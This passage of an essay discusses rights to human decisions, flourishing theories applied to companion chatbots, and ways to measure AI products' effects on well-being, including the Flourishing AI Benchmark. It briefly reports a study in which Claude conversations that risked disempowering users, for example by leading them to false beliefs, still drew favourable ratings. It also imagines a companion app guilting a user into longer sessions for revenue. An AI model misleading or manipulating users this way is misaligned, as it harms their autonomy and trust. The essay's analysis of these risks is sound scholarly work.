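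Susienka's second argument is about the people who hand decisions over. Judges who have to apply a law to one person after another keep facing the question of whether it is just. If software applied it for them, they might stop asking, and citizens more generally might stop feeling responsible for what their society does. This prediction is plausible, but she supports it mainly with the philosopher John Dewey's ideas about democracy rather than with evidence from places that have automated such decisions.

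The two arguments have different implications when a defendant would prefer an AI judge, perhaps after years of biased treatment by human ones. Susienka wouldn't necessarily object, which fits her first argument, since people can often waive what others owe them. But the defendant can't accept the harm to judges and citizens on their behalf, so if her second argument is sound, a court would still have a reason to refuse.

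### Responsibility and mercy

Pope Leo XIV gives responsibility a prominent place in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026 (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026), the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter with which Leo XIII began modern papal teaching on social and economic questions. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the release of *Magnifica Humanitas*.

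Case and VanderWeele read the encyclical as mainly about society rather than the nature of AI. The Pope opposes a "technocratic paradigm" in which efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. He judges progress by principles from Catholic social teaching, including the dignity of each person, the common good, managing goods as locally as possible, and a social order in which even the weakest can live with dignity. He also worries that easy results from AI will weaken people's judgment, and that simulated conversation will make them want real relationships less. He thinks education about AI should include learning when not to use it.

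He sees work as part of a good life, "a normal path toward maturity", and not only a source of income. He therefore wants employers who introduce AI to take verifiable steps to protect jobs, retrain workers and involve them in the process. Case and VanderWeele conclude that welfare payments alone would not be enough for people to flourish.

The Pope also holds that AI has no experiences, feels no joy and doesn't understand what it produces. Philosophers dispute such claims, but he makes them only in passing, and many of his practical demands don't depend on them. For weapons, besides the ban on automating lethal force, he asks for personal responsibility, a way to retrace how a decision came about and enough time for people to deliberate. That last demand would matter even if the machine had feelings, because it could still act too fast for anyone to deliberate.

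These demands would also suit a benefits office. Suppose software stops a man's housing benefit because he sent in a form three days late, and he was late because his mother was dying. Even if a named official answered for the decision and could retrace every step of it, the man would still lose his home, because the software applied the rule correctly. He needs mercy, meaning that someone with the authority to enforce the rule chooses not to.

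The usual argument for leaving mercy to people, that software is rigid, is no longer very convincing, because the office could use a language model that reads the man's letter and is allowed to make exceptions. Anyone who still insisted on an official would have to argue that mercy counts only when it comes from someone who can understand what the man has lost. That argument would depend on the disputed claims about what AI lacks.

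The American law professor Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. That is true, but a prisoner who has no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask for one. Similarly, the man could have a right to put his case to an official who is free to refuse.

### The people harmed by human decisions

Huq's article is mainly about decisions that states make in large numbers, such as who gets bail or welfare. He looks for a general justification for a right to a human decision and doesn't find one.

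He argues that accuracy doesn't provide it, because algorithms often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks both can do. He cites an estimate that relying on an algorithm instead of judges for release decisions in domestic violence cases could reduce the share of those released who reoffend from 20% to 10%. If the estimate is right, keeping the judges would mean more victims. Susienka is concerned with the respect judges owe the people in front of them, but most of these victims would never appear at the hearing.

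Human judges are also inconsistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and a defendant could get six months more just for being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. But people wrote the guidelines and judges applied them, so this is better evidence for binding rules than for AI. Huq also gives more relevant evidence from probation, where officers' predictions became less accurate when they overrode an assessment tool's risk scores for offenders.

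Algorithms can be biased too. Susienka describes how COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, wrongly flagged black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Huq agrees that such patterns are serious, but notes that different measures of false alarms generally can't all be equal across groups. Bringing back human judges wouldn't solve that problem, and it might add errors of its own.

The case that best supports a human decision is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got the error corrected only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right to human review would also attract people the system had correctly refused, and some of them would win their appeals. He expects those with money and education to appeal most. He would rather fix the data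 and audit the whole system. That might well prevent more errors in the long run, but it wouldn't help Taylor find housing in the meantime. Complaints like hers are also one way an agency learns that its data is wrong.

On dignity, Huq points out that a hearing can be humiliating. A stranger goes through someone's failings, perhaps in public, and may dislike that person. Some people might feel more respected by a form that no person reads. This is a problem for Susienka's argument that defendants gain from having a person look closely at their lives. People probably differ on this, which is a reason to let them choose.

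In place of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively suggests a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. This is broader than the statistical meaning of "calibrated", which is that predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. The system should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he says that what this requires still needs to be worked out. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public's preference for human ones may fade.

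Other scholars accept only part of this. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the flaws of human decision-makers don't by themselves justify using machines instead, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees with Huq in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity. But he wants to replace it with other ways to foster human agency, including letting people shape automated decisions beforehand and contest them afterwards.

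Susienka wrongly lists Huq among the supporters of a right to a human decision, but the two disagree less than Huq's conclusion suggests. Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, now and for the foreseeable future. That would keep many trials with human judges, perhaps more than he intends. He counts bail as a prediction, which it partly is. But someone still has to make the ethical decision of whether a given chance of reoffending, such as 20%, is high enough to lock a person up.

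### What each argument rules out

The Pope's rule on lethal force is the only outright ban among these arguments. Chang's argument comes close to a ban for choices about a person's own life, since an app that picks someone's career can't commit to it for them. The argument still allows the app to give advice and an algorithm to allocate livers under a rule that people have chosen.

Mercy and the correction of mistakes require only that someone like Taylor, or the man who sent his form in late, can reach an official with the power to change the result. The software can still make the first decision, which stands unless someone challenges it.

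An appeal wouldn't satisfy Susienka, because she thinks someone should bear the weight of a decision even when it is correct and nobody complains, so a judge or doctor has to make the original decision. She applies this only where the relationship already exists and the stakes are high, and even there she accepts that a society might knowingly give up some respect to get better or faster decisions.

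None of these arguments rules out letting the acne clinic's software prescribe, as long as patients can choose between the gentle cream and the harsh one and can reach someone who can correct a mistake. Mild acne is rarely life-changing, and a patient who signs up through an app may have no doctor there to begin with. Using similar software to decide when to stop treating cancer patients would be much harder to defend against Susienka's argument, even if the software were never wrong.

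## Flourishing as a test of an AI product or use

Almost everyone agrees that clear skin is better than acne, so the clinic can tell whether its software helps patients without settling what makes a life good. Companion chatbots are harder to judge. People talk to them like friends or partners, and many users enjoy these conversations and come back every day. Critics think the conversations make those users' lives worse. Critics and users could agree on how a user spends every hour of the week and still disagree about whether the chatbot is good for that person.

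### Five accounts of a good life

Suppose Daniel, 29, has moved to a city where he knows nobody. He talks to a companion chatbot for two hours most evenings, enjoys it and wants to carry on. He hopes to have a family one day, but he has dropped out of a weekly football game where he was starting to make friends.

On one account, well-being is getting what you want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems could have well-being of their own, describes this as perhaps the most popular theory. Companies can apply it simply by counting subscriptions and good ratings, and Daniel's chatbot easily passes. But people like some things that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users of the chatbot Claude gave favourable ratings, at least in the short term, to conversations that risked disempowering them, for example by leading them to false beliefs. A more careful version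 of the account includes only the wants Daniel would have if he were well informed and had thought things over. The result then depends on whether he would still want the chatbot after learning how it was affecting his chances of having a family.

If well-being is feeling happy, the verdict may depend on when someone asks him. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with users put them in a slightly better mood than an AI that avoided one, but the effect faded over a month and their emotional and social health did not improve. Many philosophers also reject this account because of the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they wanted while they lay in a tank. Most people who say they would refuse to plug in seem to want more from life than pleasant feelings.

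An assessor could instead use a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure. Daniel has gained some pleasure and probably lost some friendship. The assessor has to weigh the gain against the loss and decide whether the chatbot counts as a friend.

Aristotle thought that people live well by exercising their human capacities well. Among these capacities, Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, single out sociability, reason and communication. On this account, what Daniel does matters more than what he receives, and two hours with a partner that never needs anything from him gives him little practice at being a friend. Ober and Tasioulas think AI systems should be "intelligent tools", not friends or lovers. They would presumably reject the chatbot as a companion, but might accept the same software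 as a way to rehearse a difficult conversation with a real person.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the last account, which concerns capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. On this account, Daniel has lost little if he could go back to football next week but prefers to stay in, and a great deal if he has become too nervous to talk to strangers, even if he spends his evenings the same way in both cases.

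*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) declines to choose between theories of this kind. It argues that the elements support one another, because good character helps people reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. The elements often do support one another, which is one reason the acne software is easy to judge. But Daniel is getting what he wants at some cost to his friendships, so the argument doesn't help in judging his case.

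### Six domains and three groups of products

In *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (2026), VanderWeele and Teubner of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program make the most direct attempt to turn flourishing into a test of products. They too take flourishing to cover every part of a person's life and its surroundings, but they stress that it is a matter of degree. Nobody flourishes perfectly, so an assessor has to ask whether a product moves people closer to flourishing or further away.

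They divide flourishing into six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They regard the first five as ends in themselves and money as an important means to them. An existing questionnaire has two questions on each domain.

The choice of domains can affect the verdict. The psychologist Carol Ryff's list, which VanderWeele and Teubner also discuss, includes autonomy, while theirs does not. An app that made all of a user's decisions well might do fine on their six domains but badly on Ryff's list. Harvard's AI and Flourishing Initiative uses a different set of six, including planetary well-being. VanderWeele and Teubner accept that their list isn't complete and say that others could apply the same approach with different domains.

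They then sort products into three groups. Some are beneficial or at worst neutral, such as AI that plans train journeys, helps with statistics or assists in surgery. Others are likely to do harm in the long run, and relational chatbots are their main example. The rest help up to a point and then become counterproductive. A program that helps autistic children practise conversation might be useful for months, but would start to do harm if a child used it to avoid other children.

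The test applies to products rather than to the underlying technology. VanderWeele and Teubner note that nearly identical algorithms could help a researcher analyse data or do a student's homework, and that the homework product is likely to impede learning. They would also count effects on people who never use a product, such as the programmers whom code-writing software may badly harm by replacing them, even if it is excellent for its users.

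Evidence can move a product from one group to another, so the sorting meets one requirement for a criterion. It handles conflicts between values less well, because the six domains don't show which effect should count more when a product makes people happier but weakens their relationships. VanderWeele and Teubner also give no general method for finding the point at which a helpful product becomes harmful. A developer of the autism program could set such a point in advance, for example by planning to end the sessions if the children aren't talking more with classmates after three months.

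VanderWeele and Teubner come closest to a rule for conflicts when they claim that AI's benefits are mostly instrumental, while many of its threats are to things that are good in themselves. Software that finds a source quickly is useful as a means to something else. Reasoning, making things and loving people are parts of a good life, and they argue that nobody can outsource these and still flourish. Someone who asks an AI system for a poem may get a better one than they would have written, but they haven't written a poem themselves.

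This is a good reason for caution with poems and friendships, but it is a poor general rule. An instrumental benefit can be enormous, since a patient saved by robotic surgery regains their health and every other good in life. The classification also doesn't fit companion chatbots well. Happiness is one of the five domains that VanderWeele and Teubner treat as ends, so relieving someone's loneliness with a chatbot, even for an evening, is good in itself. Whether there is an intrinsic loss depends on what the chatbot replaces, and a married woman with plenty of friends who chats to a fictional detective on the train may only be giving up a crossword.

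### Should companies discontinue relational chatbots?

VanderWeele and Teubner conclude that developers should discontinue "most or all" relational and social chatbots, and that users should give them up. They argue that developers who continue should have to justify their products and be morally and legally accountable if these hinder human relationships. In a later article for general readers, *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, VanderWeele says more bluntly that relational chatbots should be eliminated.

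They argue that these chatbots take up time and motivation that would otherwise go into meeting people, and that an endlessly agreeable companion gives users unrealistic expectations of friends and partners. Both effects are plausible, but the evidence for lasting harm is too weak to support their conclusion. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed 439 Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained use to lower well-being, mainly through less time with people in person. The associations were small, and some users may have turned to the chatbot because they were already seeing less of other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a three-week randomised trial that found no overall effect on loneliness or social health, though three weeks may be too short to show one.

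Averages may also conceal large differences between users. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, describes identical systems intensifying users' existing emotional states, with good results for some and bad for others. A housebound man who has outlived his friends gives up much less than Daniel does. If effects vary this much, relational chatbots look more like products that help some people up to a point than simply harmful ones.

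*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that changing a chatbot or shutting it down can also harm emotionally dependent users. A company that accepted VanderWeele and Teubner's conclusion would therefore do better to stop taking new users and help existing ones leave gradually than to shut the service down overnight.

VanderWeele and Teubner's best argument concerns people who don't use chatbots. If half the students in a hall of residence spend their evenings with AI companions, the other half have fewer people to meet, however sensible their own habits. The objection that adults may choose what is bad for them doesn't apply here, because the harm would fall on people who made no such choice. But VanderWeele and Teubner acknowledge that such effects are especially hard to measure, and nobody has yet shown that they are large.

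The case against AI companions is stronger for children. VanderWeele and Teubner cite a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried one, and a fourteen-year-old who is still learning how to be a friend has more to lose than a pensioner. For adults, VanderWeele and Teubner's demand that developers justify these products is better supported than their call to discontinue them. They ask for studies of the long-term effects on loneliness and relationships to inform the decision, so they could have made their conclusion depend on the results.

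VanderWeele and Teubner both declare financial interests. VanderWeele receives consulting fees from the company Gloo and a share of Harvard's revenue from licensing to Gloo. Teubner is a co-founder, director and shareholder of Filter Labs. VanderWeele and Teubner could still be right, but they recommend the Harvard questionnaire for evaluating AI products, so a company that plans to adopt it should ask who would earn money from that.

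### More than good results

VanderWeele and Teubner want developers to consider a wider range of effects. The Oxford philosopher Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that how effects come about also matters, so considering a wider range of them is not enough. He mainly criticises the view, which he finds in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, that the right thing to do is whatever best fulfils human preferences overall.

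Tasioulas thinks the objections to that view are fatal. Adding up preferences can override people's rights. If enough Romans enjoyed watching lions eat Christians, their enjoyment could outweigh the Christians' wish to live. Preferences may also rest on prejudice or false information, or people may have learned to want very little because they live under oppression. He thinks ethics must include reflection on what people should prefer, which a tally of existing preferences leaves out.

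His alternative, which he calls humanistic ethics, has three main features. It recognises many values, with no single scale for comparing them. Teaching might be a better career for someone than surgery without any one career being the best, a view similar to Chang's on hard choices. Humanistic ethics also values how a decision is made, as well as its outcome. Tasioulas suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in a cancer diagnosis, but that having a machine hand down a criminal sentence would lose something valuable in the relationship between citizens, even if the machine were less biased than a judge.

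The third feature is participation. Tasioulas imagines a government putting a happiness drug in the water supply. People would feel wonderful without having done anything, and he takes this to show that well-being is at its core successful engagement in worthwhile activities. He applies the same reasoning to jobs, arguing that if AI takes over most work, a basic income would replace the wages, but people would still need to find fulfilment elsewhere, in art, friendship, play or religion. He would rather companies used AI to make work more interesting and less dangerous.

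An assessor can use participation to distinguish products with equally good results. Suppose one writing app composes a best man's speech from a few facts about the groom, another criticises the best man's own drafts, and both lead to a speech that the guests love. Only the second app has the best man work out for himself what he wants to say about his friend. The same reasoning would not suit a tax return, which most people would be happy never to prepare again. Assessors therefore need a view about which activities are worth doing for their own sake, and people will disagree about some of them. Tasioulas's pluralism also means that several designs may be acceptable, so it is more useful for ruling out bad products than for picking the best one.

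### When help becomes control

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to build a formal model of what it takes for an AI system to benefit someone. The model starts with a person's resources *x*, such as money or books; their characteristics *c*, such as eyesight; and the conditions *s* of their society, such as whether a bus runs to the library. A way of using the resources, *f*, produces a combination of things the person does and is:

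*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

A person's freedom, *Q*, is the set of all the combinations of things they could do and be. A woman who is losing her sight may own hundreds of novels but be unable to read them, so reading is not in her *Q*. Software that reads aloud could let her enjoy the novels again.

London and Heidari then pick out two groups of combinations within *Q*. *Q*\* contains the combinations in which the person reaches at least a minimum level of every basic capability, such as bodily health, practical reason and relationships with others. *M* contains the combinations that no other combination in *Q* beats, judged by the person's own considered values. The model scores each of the person's goals separately, so career and family, for example, don't have to be put on the same scale. One combination beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least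 one.

An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if it leaves the person at least one life in *Q*\* and, for every life that was in *M*, one that is at least as good by their own values. Other benefits can't compensate for falling below a minimum level, so no amount of convenience can make up for leaving someone without any way to stay healthy. London and Heidari therefore have part of the rule for conflicts that VanderWeele and Teubner lack.

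A system can be permissible without providing a meaningful benefit. A smart speaker lets people play music without having to find their phone, but for many people that benefit is trivial. London and Heidari reserve "meaningful" benefit for systems that improve basic capabilities or help people carry out their life plans. Their example is an assistant that helps an older person with early cognitive decline plan meals, stay within a budget and avoid buying the same things twice, so they can keep living independently.

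Taken literally, the second condition is too strict. Suppose a programmer loves her work above all else, and new software eliminates her job. If no life still open to her is as good by her own values, the condition would forbid the software even if it helped millions of people. London and Heidari say they have not addressed how to prioritise different people's interests, and any real decision about deployment would need a way to do so.

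They also treat a person's values as fixed and consider only the time of the interaction. Those assumptions suit the meal planner but not the companion chatbot, which might slowly change what Daniel wants. If he stops wanting a family after a year of conversations, the model provides no way to decide whether to judge the chatbot by his old values or his new ones.

The model is more helpful on paternalism, which means interfering with someone for their own good. London and Heidari adapt an example in which a woman absorbed in conversation steps onto a downtown train, and her friend, who knows she wants to go uptown, pulls her off. They think such interference is justified only if four conditions hold. The friend must know what the woman would choose by her own values, and the woman must be missing some fact that would change her choice. The friend must have no way to tell her in time, and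 the interference must not burden her more than the mistake would.

A son who installs a monitoring system in his mother's home may fail the first condition. He puts her safety ahead of her privacy, but she may value her privacy more. If he threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts the system, he is also coercing her. London and Heidari define exploitation as steering a person's choices for one's own or a third party's material gain, without regard to that person's life plan. A companion app that made Daniel feel guilty for logging off, because longer sessions earned more revenue, would be exploiting him even if he enjoyed using it. Domination is broader because the motive need not be material gain. The dominating party has enough power over someone's information or circumstances to get the choice it wants, whatever that person values.

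The same conditions count against banning companion chatbots for the sake of the adults who use them. A government could tell Daniel about the research and let him decide, so a ban would not meet the condition that there is no way to inform him. A ban to protect other people would not be paternalistic. London and Heidari also limit their model to competent adults, so this argument doesn't help a company that wants to sell companions to children. A company that stops offering a chatbot because it no longer wants to profit from one isn't forcing anyone to live differently, though it should still consider the users who depend on the chatbot.

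### Whose idea of a good life?

People disagree about what a good life is, both across cultures and within families. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast the Confucian emphasis on harmony and obligations to others with the Buddhist search for freedom from craving and the existentialist view that people should choose their own way of life. Suppose a young woman asks an assistant whether to leave her job and run her parents' shop. An assistant whose developer equates flourishing with independence might gently discourage her. If it gave similar advice to millions of people, one company's idea of a good life could spread much further than any single adviser's.

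VanderWeele and Teubner reply that people nearly everywhere value their six domains, though they accept that some elements of flourishing vary between cultures and want more research outside the West. This only partly answers the objection, because the woman and her parents may all value relationships and financial security and still disagree about what a good daughter should do.

Ober and Tasioulas think there are objective truths about how to live, but that these allow for very different good lives, such as a research scientist's and a care worker's. They reject the liberal view, which they associate with John Rawls, that the state should stay neutral between ideas of the good life. They side instead with liberals such as John Stuart Mill, who counted freedom as an important part of flourishing. They also argue that coerced choices can't be virtuous, which limits what a state can do to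 make people better. A city could ban Daniel's chatbot, but the ban would not make him a good friend to anyone. Keeping the football pitch open and well lit might do more for him.

*Positive Alignment* is the fullest reply to the worry that developers will impose their own views. In it, Laukkonen and colleagues argue that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm. They want systems that also support flourishing, in ways that are "pluralistic" and "user-authored". Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They write in their own names, but their employers would build many of the systems they describe.

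Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help them act in line with their own deeper goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. They compare a good system to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients rely on superior knowledge but keep the final say. Users could choose a system that simply follows instructions or one that sometimes pushes back. They also imagine a market in which charities and communities sell sets of values to run on top of a general model, such as a package for homeschooling parents.

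This would make it much harder for one company to impose a single view, but the developer would not be neutral, because it would still decide which packages to offer and how a model behaves for the many users who never open the settings. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that nobody can design such a system neutrally. They also leave open who has the standing to define flourishing, and when an AI system may resist what a user says they want in order to protect that user's long-term flourishing.

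### Failing a product its users like

Even when users write the standard, a popular product can fail it, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, because they don't think a system should satisfy every preference regardless of whether it is appropriate. Like London and Heidari, they distinguish passing preferences from considered values, and a product can satisfy the former without serving the latter. Suppose that when Daniel signs up for an app, he writes that he wants company for his first few months, some practice at talking to people, and to be playing football again by spring. When spring comes, he is using the app more than ever but hasn't played once. Even if he gives it five stars, the app has failed by his own standard.

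For this to work, users have to set their goals before the habit forms, and someone has to check what happened instead of asking users whether they are satisfied. Daniel must be free to change his mind, but the app could make him wait a week before a new goal takes effect. London and Heidari describe a similar arrangement in which people install software that stops them from sending messages while drunk. The restriction is acceptable because users choose it while sober, and because it is narrow and temporary.

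A harder case is a woman who knows the evidence, writes at the outset that she wants an AI partner and no human one, and never changes her mind. The product would pass a user-authored standard. To fail it on her behalf, an assessor would have to hold that human love is good for her even though she doesn't want it, as a defender of a list of goods might. Under London and Heidari's model, her choice would merit support as long as she could still choose otherwise. If she wrote her standard only after a year with the chatbot, it would be much weaker evidence, because the conversations might have shaped it.

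A company also has to judge one product for all its users. London and Heidari suggest that makers of mass-market products could work from common or average life plans. But if four in five users met their own goals and the rest lost touch with everyone they had hoped to stay close to, the average result could still look excellent. A company that treated human contact as a minimum for every user would have to find the users who had lost it and change the product for them, even if all the others were happy.

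## Measuring effects on flourishing before and after deployment

A company has to measure more than sales and star ratings to find the users who have lost touch with people. It can grade a system's answers or run a trial before deployment, and follow the system's users afterwards. Both the trial and the follow-up require a way to measure how someone's life is going.

### Twelve questions

The questionnaire that VanderWeele and Teubner recommend has two questions for each of their six domains. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases all twelve. For happiness, people rate how satisfied they are with life as a whole and how happy they usually feel. For health, they rate their physical and mental health. For meaning, they report whether they understand their purpose in life and find what they do worthwhile. For character, they report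 whether they act to promote good in all circumstances and can give up some happiness now for more later. For relationships, they report whether they are content with their friendships and whether their relationships are as satisfying as they would like. The last two questions are about how much they worry about monthly living expenses and about safety, food or housing.

People answer each question in the questionnaire with a number from 0 to 10, where 10 is best, and the score for each domain is the average of two answers. The questionnaire is short enough for a company to give it to the same people before they start using a product and again months later.

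The twelve-question survey suits some products better than others. Suppose faster treatment from the acne software raises patients' answers about how happy they usually feel by 0.6 points and changes nothing else. The happiness score rises by 0.3, and the average of all twelve answers by only 0.05, which a clinic could easily miss. The clinic would learn more from photographs of patients' skin and a question about whether they go out more. It could still use the twelve questions to look for unexpected harm.

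The questions on relationships measure how content people are with them, not how often they see anyone. If Daniel's chatbot gradually stopped him wanting company, he could score 9 for relationships without having met a friend in months. Someone who thinks well-being is getting what you want would accept that score, but someone who thinks friendship is good for people whether or not they want it would not.

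*Optimising for Flourishing*, which Teubner wrote with John Bremen and the Harvard researcher Keyun Ruan, argues that surveys alone are too slow and expensive for most companies. It recommends combining them with records of behaviour, such as how often people meet others or take sick leave. Records would help in Daniel's case, but they can be ambiguous. If more employees use a counselling service after their company adopts AI, they may be more distressed, or the company may have made counselling easier to get.

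### From a score to an effect

*Optimising for Flourishing* also has formulas for turning such scores into a verdict on a product. The total for a population is each person's flourishing multiplied by a weight and added up:

*F* = *ω*₁*F*₁ + *ω*₂*F*₂ + … + *ω*ₙ*F*ₙ

The weights allow an assessor to count some people more than others, such as those who are worst off. An "expanded form" then makes *F* a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being:

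*F* = *ω*₁PW + *ω*₂EW + *ω*₃FW + *ω*₄RW + *ω*₅SW + *ω*₆PLW

The two formulas use the same weights, *ω*, for persons and for dimensions, although these are separate decisions. A city might want to count its poorest residents double without thinking that money matters twice as much as health. It would need one set of weights, *v*, for persons and another, *w*, for dimensions:

*F* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ (Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*F*ᵢⱼ)

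Here *F*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s score on dimension *j*. The weights on people and the weights on dimensions should each add up to 1. The paper requires this only for dimensions, so if every person has a weight of 1, *F* rises whenever the population grows, and 2,000 miserable users could produce a higher *F* than 1,000 happy ones.

Return on Flourishing, or RoF, is the change in *F* divided by the cost, *C*:

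RoF = (*F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*ₜ) / *C*

If an app costs $20 per user and users' average score rises from 7.0 in January to 7.3 in May, the app returns 0.015 points per dollar.

This formula compares users with their own past. The stated aim of the paper is to measure a product's counterfactual contribution, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the product. The two can have opposite signs. Perhaps people are simply happier in May, and a control group without the app went from 7.0 to 7.4. The effect of the app is then

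(7.3 − 7.0) − (7.4 − 7.0) = −0.1

and its return is −0.005 points per dollar. The users are happier than they were in January, but the app has made them slightly less happy than they would have been.

This correction works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the app. Random assignment makes that likely, at least in large groups. Comparing people who chose to sign up with people who didn't is much riskier. For example, many people might download a companion app just after a break-up, and most of them would have felt better by May anyway.

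Dividing by cost also gives misleading rankings when the effect is negative. If two apps both lower flourishing by 0.1 points, and one costs $10 per user while the other costs $100, their returns are −0.01 and −0.001 points per dollar. The expensive app ranks higher, although it does the same harm and wastes more money. Assessors should therefore compare returns only between products that raise flourishing.

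In a companion paper, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) deliberately avoids equations. She argues that assessors should first decide whose lives count, what to compare the result with and how long to wait, so that the mathematics follows these choices and doesn't conceal them. The confusion over weights is an example of what can go wrong when assessors don't make these choices first.

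### Combining the domains

Suppose a trial of a companion chatbot, with a control group whose scores all stay at 7.0, gives these averages for its users:

| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Meaning | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Health | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Character | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Financial security | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Relationships | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0 | 7.08 |
| Geometric mean | 7.0 | 6.88 |

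The arithmetic mean of the six scores rises slightly, so a company that used it would approve the chatbot. The company would reject the chatbot if it used the geometric mean, the sixth root of the six scores multiplied together, because that mean falls. It would also reject the chatbot if it required a score of at least 5 in every domain, because the relationships score ends at 4.

If the company uses the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain in happiness makes up for a one-point loss in relationships, however low the relationships score falls. The loss would cancel out the chatbot's gains only if that score fell to 3.5. Weights change how large a gain is needed to offset a loss, but they still allow the offset. If relationships counted double, the mean would be 6.64 and the chatbot would fail, so whoever sets the weights may also decide whether the chatbot passes.

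The geometric mean depends on proportional changes. Going from 7 to 8.5 is a gain of about a fifth, while going from 7 to 4 is a loss of more than two-fifths. The lower a domain's score, the more the mean falls when that domain loses another point, and a zero in any domain makes the whole score zero. This suits someone who thinks a good life needs at least a little of everything. Gains in some domains can still offset losses in others, and the chatbot would pass if relationships ended at 4.5.

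The geometric mean also assumes that zero on the questionnaire means none of the good in question, which is hard to establish for a question about contentment. How the answers are numbered can change whether the mean rises or falls. If relationships ended at 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the geometric mean would fall, but it would rise if the same answers were numbered from 1 to 11.

A floor commits the company to the view that some losses can't be made up for, as in London and Heidari's model. The company then has to defend setting it at 5 rather than 4 or 6. A floor also can't rank two products that both pass, so the company still needs some kind of mean. If the company looked only at final scores, it would also reject products that help people who start below the floor. For example, an app that arranges visits might raise a housebound man's score for relationships from 3 to 4, leaving him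 better off but still below 5. The company could avoid this by rejecting only products that push people below the floor or further beneath it.

The company also has to apply the floor to each user rather than to the average. Otherwise, a product that left half its users at 9 for relationships and the other half at 2 would pass with an average of 5.5.

The decision rules in *Optimising for Flourishing* are much better than its formula. Under these rules, a company should normally expand a product only if the counterfactual return is positive, no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed beforehand, and no group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under other reasonable weights, and no feasible alternative should do better. Ruan and her co-authors illustrate this with an invented company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs in stages, so departments still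 waiting can serve as a control group. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy and financial security, so the company has to redesign the jobs before expanding further.

### Grading a model's answers

Trials take time, and a developer may want some idea of a model's effects before anyone uses it. Hilliard and colleagues published the Flourishing AI Benchmark in July 2025 as an attempt to provide this. They work for Valkyrie Intelligence or for Gloo, the company that pays VanderWeele consulting fees.

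The benchmark adds faith and spirituality to the six domains, although VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components. It began with 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters had a fixed correct answer, and many of these came from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The others ask for advice, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?"

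A language model playing an expert in the domain grades each answer using yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone could act on the advice. Harmful or evasive answers score zero. Judge models for other domains also grade an answer if they classify it as relevant to those domains. For example, advice on retirement savings that suggests talking to one's family can earn a score for relationships.

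Each domain therefore has three scores: one for factual questions, one for advice within the domain, and one for advice on other subjects that touches on the domain. The benchmark combines these into a domain score with a geometric mean, then combines the seven domain scores into an overall score in the same way. OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25 for faith, so its combined faith score was 43. Its overall score of 72 was the highest of the 28 models that Hilliard and colleagues tested. They set 90 as the threshold for strong alignment with flourishing, but acknowledged that it was somewhat arbitrary.

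Some of the scores look unreliable. A typical factual question on character describes two actions and offers four answers about which of them is wrong, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. GPT-4o mini was right 6% of the time, yet scored 85 for its advice on character. A problem with the questions or the marking is a more likely cause of such a low result than poor moral judgment.

Gloo later cut the test to 807 questions and increased the share that ask for advice. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports results from December 2025 for 20 models, which averaged 78, with a high of 85. The same o3 model scored 72 in July and 84 in December, so comparing the two sets of results directly would greatly overestimate how much models had improved.

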